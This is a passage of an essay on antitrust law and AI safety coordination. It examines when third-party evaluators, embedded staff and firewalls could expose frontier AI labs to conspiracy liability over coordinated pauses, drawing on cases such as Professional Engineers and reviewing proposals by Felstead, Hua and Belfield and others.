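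In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) calls this arrangement more defensible than a contract among the labs, but thinks it would still work like a coordinated restraint because one firm's failure reduces another's output. Separate contracts would do little to hide the rim (the agreement among the labs), since each contract would refer to what the other labs' models had done. Felstead sees little risk in a pause that each lab chooses for itself and no risk in one that the law requires.

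Felstead also points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause work would prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A more effective evaluator would therefore produce better evidence for a plaintiff. A dated report telling four labs that one of them had started a forbidden training run would be more useful in court than most of the evidence the FTC had against Toys "R" Us.

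A safer evaluator would check promises that do not depend on what rivals do. For example, each lab could decide for itself to test every model for 60 days before release, and the evaluator could report publicly whether the lab had done so. Rivals would see the report, but they could not enforce the promise and would not have to match it. But this would not satisfy a lab that will wait only if the others do. Anthropic has said it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is the kind of condition the toy makers gave Goddu.

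If Congress required the slowdown, an evaluator checking compliance would be helping to enforce the law. Stan notes that the *Buist* complaint alleges that no agency compelled the labs' conduct.

### An employee who moves

If a researcher embedded at lab A learns a cheaper way to train models and later suggests it while working inside lab B, lab A has lost a secret. But lab A never agreed to the transfer, so there is no rim, and competition may have become fiercer. A plaintiff would need evidence that lab A wanted her to share the method, perhaps because she was bringing back lab B's methods.

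Lab A could sue her under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and could also sue lab B if lab B knew or should have known that the method was stolen. If the theft was wilful, a court can add damages of up to twice the loss. The Act does not stop her from using her general skill, but that skill can be hard to separate from the stolen method.

The evaluator would also struggle to keep her from taking a job at lab B, because California law voids most non-compete clauses. If the labs agreed with each other not to hire the evaluator's staff for a year, that would protect secrets, but it could also be an illegal agreement among employers. In 2010, the Justice Department took action against six technology companies, including Google and Apple, for agreeing not to approach each other's employees, and four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers. A single lab's promise not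 to recruit the staff embedded with it is easier to defend as an ancillary restraint, one reasonably necessary to a legitimate contract.

Hua and Belfield worry about leaks when one AI company lends staff to another. They recommend strict contracts, training in competition law and keeping the visiting staff away from sales and marketing teams, but doubt that even these measures would stop every leak. They suggest using a third party's staff instead. This works less well if the third party sends the same person to both labs.

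The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, may not catch such problems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The objection is mainly about evaluators who are too lenient with a possible employer, but a researcher negotiating for a job at lab B also should not be reading lab A's secrets.

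Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns part of it, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling it. If lab B controlled the evaluator, lab A would in effect be showing its unreleased model to lab B, and a plaintiff would no longer need to rely on a hub. More than 100 people signed a stricter open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which said that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that embed evaluators with them.

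### "We don't sell AI"

An evaluator would not have a complete defence just because it sells no AI models and gains nothing when they are released late, though it would probably raise those points first. Livingston applied the per se rule to Apple because of the agreement it had organised, regardless of its place in the supply chain. In *Spectators' Communication Network v. Colonial Country Club* (2001), a dispute about radio broadcasts at golf tournaments, a federal appeals court reasoned that a firm with no direct interest in restricting competition can still be a conspirator if another member of the conspiracy entices or coerces it into knowingly helping.

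The defence is more useful when the evidence is weak. Toys "R" Us had an obvious reason to want the warehouse clubs to fail, which made the FTC's account easier to believe. A nonprofit that earns the same whenever a model is released has no comparable financial motive, but it may have other motives. Many people who test AI professionally would like the labs to slow down, and a plaintiff would look for anything they had written about it. Accenture would find this defence harder to use than METR would, because Accenture helps companies use AI.

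### Independent reasons

A lab would argue that it had its own reason to accept a threshold or delay a model, as the guitar makers had when Guitar Center offered them large orders. This defence is strong if the facts support it. If each lab in the bioweapons example had valued the reduced danger at $60 million, it would have waited even if its rivals had not, and the evaluator's assurances would not have affected its decision.

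Nobody outside a lab can observe such a number, so a court would look at what the lab wrote and did before it heard from the evaluator. A dated safety policy that already contained the threshold would help the lab's defense a great deal. Statements that the lab could not act alone, like the one executives allegedly signed in July, would weaken it. According to Felstead, Anthropic has also warned that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in front.

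The defence can also succeed for one lab and fail for another. If lab A had announced its delay before anyone approached it, and the other three had joined only after hearing assurances, lab A might escape liability while the others did not. It would lose that advantage if it let the evaluator use its plans to persuade the others, as Mattel let Toys "R" Us do.

### Public information

Labs and evaluators can also argue that everything they shared was public. That is usually enough, since customers can use public information too. But a company can use a public channel to negotiate with its rivals, as the Justice Department alleged in a 1992 case against eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected the airlines' fares and distributed them to travel agents and the airlines themselves.

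An airline would post a higher fare due to start in a few weeks, then wait to see whether the others posted the same increase. If they didn't, it could withdraw or change the fare before anyone had paid it. Travellers could in principle find these fares through a travel agent, but the government argued that travellers had little use for prices that might never take effect. The government also sued the middleman that published the fares, even though it had kept none of them secret. The defendants settled without a trial, and the settlements restricted such advance announcements.

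An evaluator that publishes a finished test is in a much better legal position, because the result gives customers information about a model they can use now or will be able to use soon. A public table showing which labs have "provisionally" accepted a threshold, updated daily until all of them have accepted it, would be uncomfortably close to the airlines' system.

If an evaluator tells the labs something a month before it tells the public, the information is private for that month. Even when a lab's promise is public, the evidence that it is keeping the promise may not be, and an evaluator that sends this evidence only to the lab's rivals gives them information they could not get from public sources.

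### Professional Engineers and the safety defence

The labs would most want to argue that they acted for safety. Engineers who design bridges and buildings made much the same argument to the Supreme Court in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

The Society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics banned competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer by reputation before discussing the fee. If they could not agree on a fee, the client could drop that engineer and approach another, but could not compare prices from several engineers. The government sued in 1972.

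The Society admitted the ban and defended it as a safety measure. The trial judge ruled against the Society without deciding whether cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court approved of leaving that question undecided, because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. Justice John Paul Stevens called the Society's argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that a restraint helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad.

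Stevens accepted that bad engineering can kill people, but so can badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts. He reasoned that an exception for every dangerous product would amount to repealing the Act. Someone who thinks competition is too dangerous in a particular industry has to persuade Congress. The Court also upheld an order that stopped the Society from even calling competitive bidding unethical. If an evaluator lost a case, a court might similarly restrict what it could recommend.

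Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. The point about third parties is weaker than it looks, because people who drive over a bridge did not hire the engineer either. A lab would therefore have to rely on the scale of the danger, and nothing in Stevens's reasoning suggests that a judge may make an exception when enough people could die. A judge might still be reluctant to order labs to race, but a lab's lawyers could not count on that.

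### When testing helps competition

The better counter-argument, which is consistent with Stevens's rule, is that testing makes competition work better. Customers can't easily judge whether a model will leak their data or follow a dangerous instruction. If an evaluator tells them, labs have a reason to compete on safety. The engineers' ban, by contrast, weakened competition by keeping clients from comparing prices.

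The Supreme Court has been receptive to arguments of this kind. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), it refused to condemn limits on dentists' advertising without a fuller inquiry, because patients find it hard to judge dental care and the limits might have reduced misleading claims. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), it said that private safety standards can greatly benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedures prevent bias. The defendant still lost, because it and other makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with 230 recruits to vote down a rival product made of plastic.

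This argument applies much better to some of an evaluator's work than to the rest. It is strong for published results, and fairly strong for an agreement among the labs to have their models tested before release, even if the test takes two weeks. The labs would be accepting a short delay to give customers useful information, and each could still release a model that scored badly.

A binding threshold is harder to defend, since it removes a choice that an informed customer might have made. The labs could reply that bystanders get no choice, but that would repeat the engineers' argument about the public. A general slowdown is the hardest to defend, because it would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

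### The legal weight of firewalls

A plaintiff without direct evidence would ask a court to infer that the evaluator had carried messages between the labs. A court is less likely to infer this if the evaluator has a good firewall, though not every security measure helps.

| Measure | Weight as evidence against a rim | Use if the labs had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on passing one lab's plans to another, even with consent | High, if staff follow it | Shows that the evaluator stayed out of it, if it did |
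| Separate staff for each lab, with records of who saw what | Fairly high | Little, because one manager can carry a promise |
| Giving a report to the labs and the public at the same time | Moderate | None, if the labs made their promises elsewhere |
| A lab's right to redact | Low to moderate, since it suggests that the lab wanted secrecy | Little, because cartel members may also keep secrets |
| Codenames, encryption and security audits | Very low | None |

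The most important safeguard is a ban on passing messages between rival labs, even when the lab sending the message consents. METR's published policy doesn't include such a ban. Codenames and encryption matter least because they protect information from outsiders but don't stop an evaluator from passing on a message when a lab asks it to.

The labs' efforts to control publication are some evidence against a conspiracy. In October, Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, 2026). But a lab that guards its methods might still be promising its rivals a delay, and the same caveat applies to Anthropic's redactions in November. A redaction right also leaves customers with less information, which weakens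 the argument that testing helps them.

A written policy gives an evaluator little protection if its staff ignore it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), hotels in Portland, Oregon, had agreed to favour suppliers that contributed to an association for attracting conventions. Hilton's managers had told the local purchasing agent not to take part, but he threatened a supplier anyway, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction. An evaluator could likewise be liable if an employee, while doing her job, broke its rules by brokering an agreement between labs on a threshold.

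An evaluator therefore must be able to show what its staff did when a lab asked for a favour. If lab A asks an employee to tell lab B about a delay, the employee should refuse in writing and record the request. That record would help the evaluator and could badly damage lab A. If the evaluator discovers that it has already been helping a conspiracy, going quiet may not be enough to withdraw. In the plasterboard case, the Supreme Court accepted that a member can withdraw by acting against the plan's purpose in a way that the other members are likely to learn about.

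Firewalls protect evaluators better than they protect labs. If the chief executives of four labs agree directly with one another to a slowdown, the evaluator's separate teams and access records may show that it wasn't involved, but they don't help the labs, because the executives still made the agreement.

### What scholars and critics propose

Of the main writers on antitrust and AI safety, Hua and Belfield deal most directly with intermediaries. They examine 14 kinds of cooperation under EU law, which also covers American companies with European customers, and repeatedly recommend a third party as the less risky choice. For example, a lab might give its competitors a "heads-up" before a release so that they can object. They think this is especially risky because it reveals future plans and gives the labs a chance to agree on a delay. Sending the plans to an outside body that applies fixed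 criteria would be safer.

Third-party evaluators also make it harder for labs to justify inspecting each other directly. EU law can excuse a restriction of competition that brings benefits, but only if the restriction is indispensable, and it usually won't be if an outsider could carry out the inspections.

Hua and Belfield set three conditions for the outside body: it should work independently of the labs that fund it, offer audits to all labs, and pass on sensitive information only in "sanitized" form, meaning aggregated or anonymised. They also warn that labs cannot use it as a conduit for collusion, citing a 2008 ruling against AC-Treuhand over an earlier cartel. Their advice is mostly sound, but aggregating or anonymising information doesn't hide very much when there are only four labs.

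Felstead focuses on direct cooperation between labs and considers an intermediary mainly as the mutual auditor of a pause. Felstead mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several labs share safety information, only briefly. Felstead wants Congress or the agencies to protect safety cooperation more clearly, and wants the research joint venture statute to allow narrow pauses.

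Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* supports a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. The bill would let companies share information about specified risks, such as help with biological weapons, and coordinate delays if they notified the Justice Department first. They would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. They would also need internal controls to stop anyone from using the shared information for other purposes. A firewall would therefore be a condition of protection as well as evidence.

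The article does not consider whether an evaluator that arranged or checked such a delay would be protected. The word "exclusively" could still cause trouble for a lab whose delay also saved it money. As an example of a cautious intermediary, the article cites the Frontier Model Forum, whose head testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter Chinese companies that copy their models' abilities. The article's authors had an interest in the bill, since they had developed an earlier proposal and their institute advised the bill's sponsors.

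Madhavi Singh is more suspicious. She writes in ProMarket about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model so that they could fix security flaws. She worries that the companies will share more than they need to, that excluded competitors will fall behind, and that safety may be a pretext. She wants such groups to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which it issued quickly to medical suppliers during the pandemic. She doesn't discuss evaluators, but this remedy would suit them too. The Just Security article objects that these reviews often take months, which is too slow for urgent research. An evaluator asking about its standing rules could wait that long.

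Others disagree about whether the labs need special treatment. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked several contributors whether existing principles are enough or the agencies should give clearer guidance.

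The government has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, but the administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.
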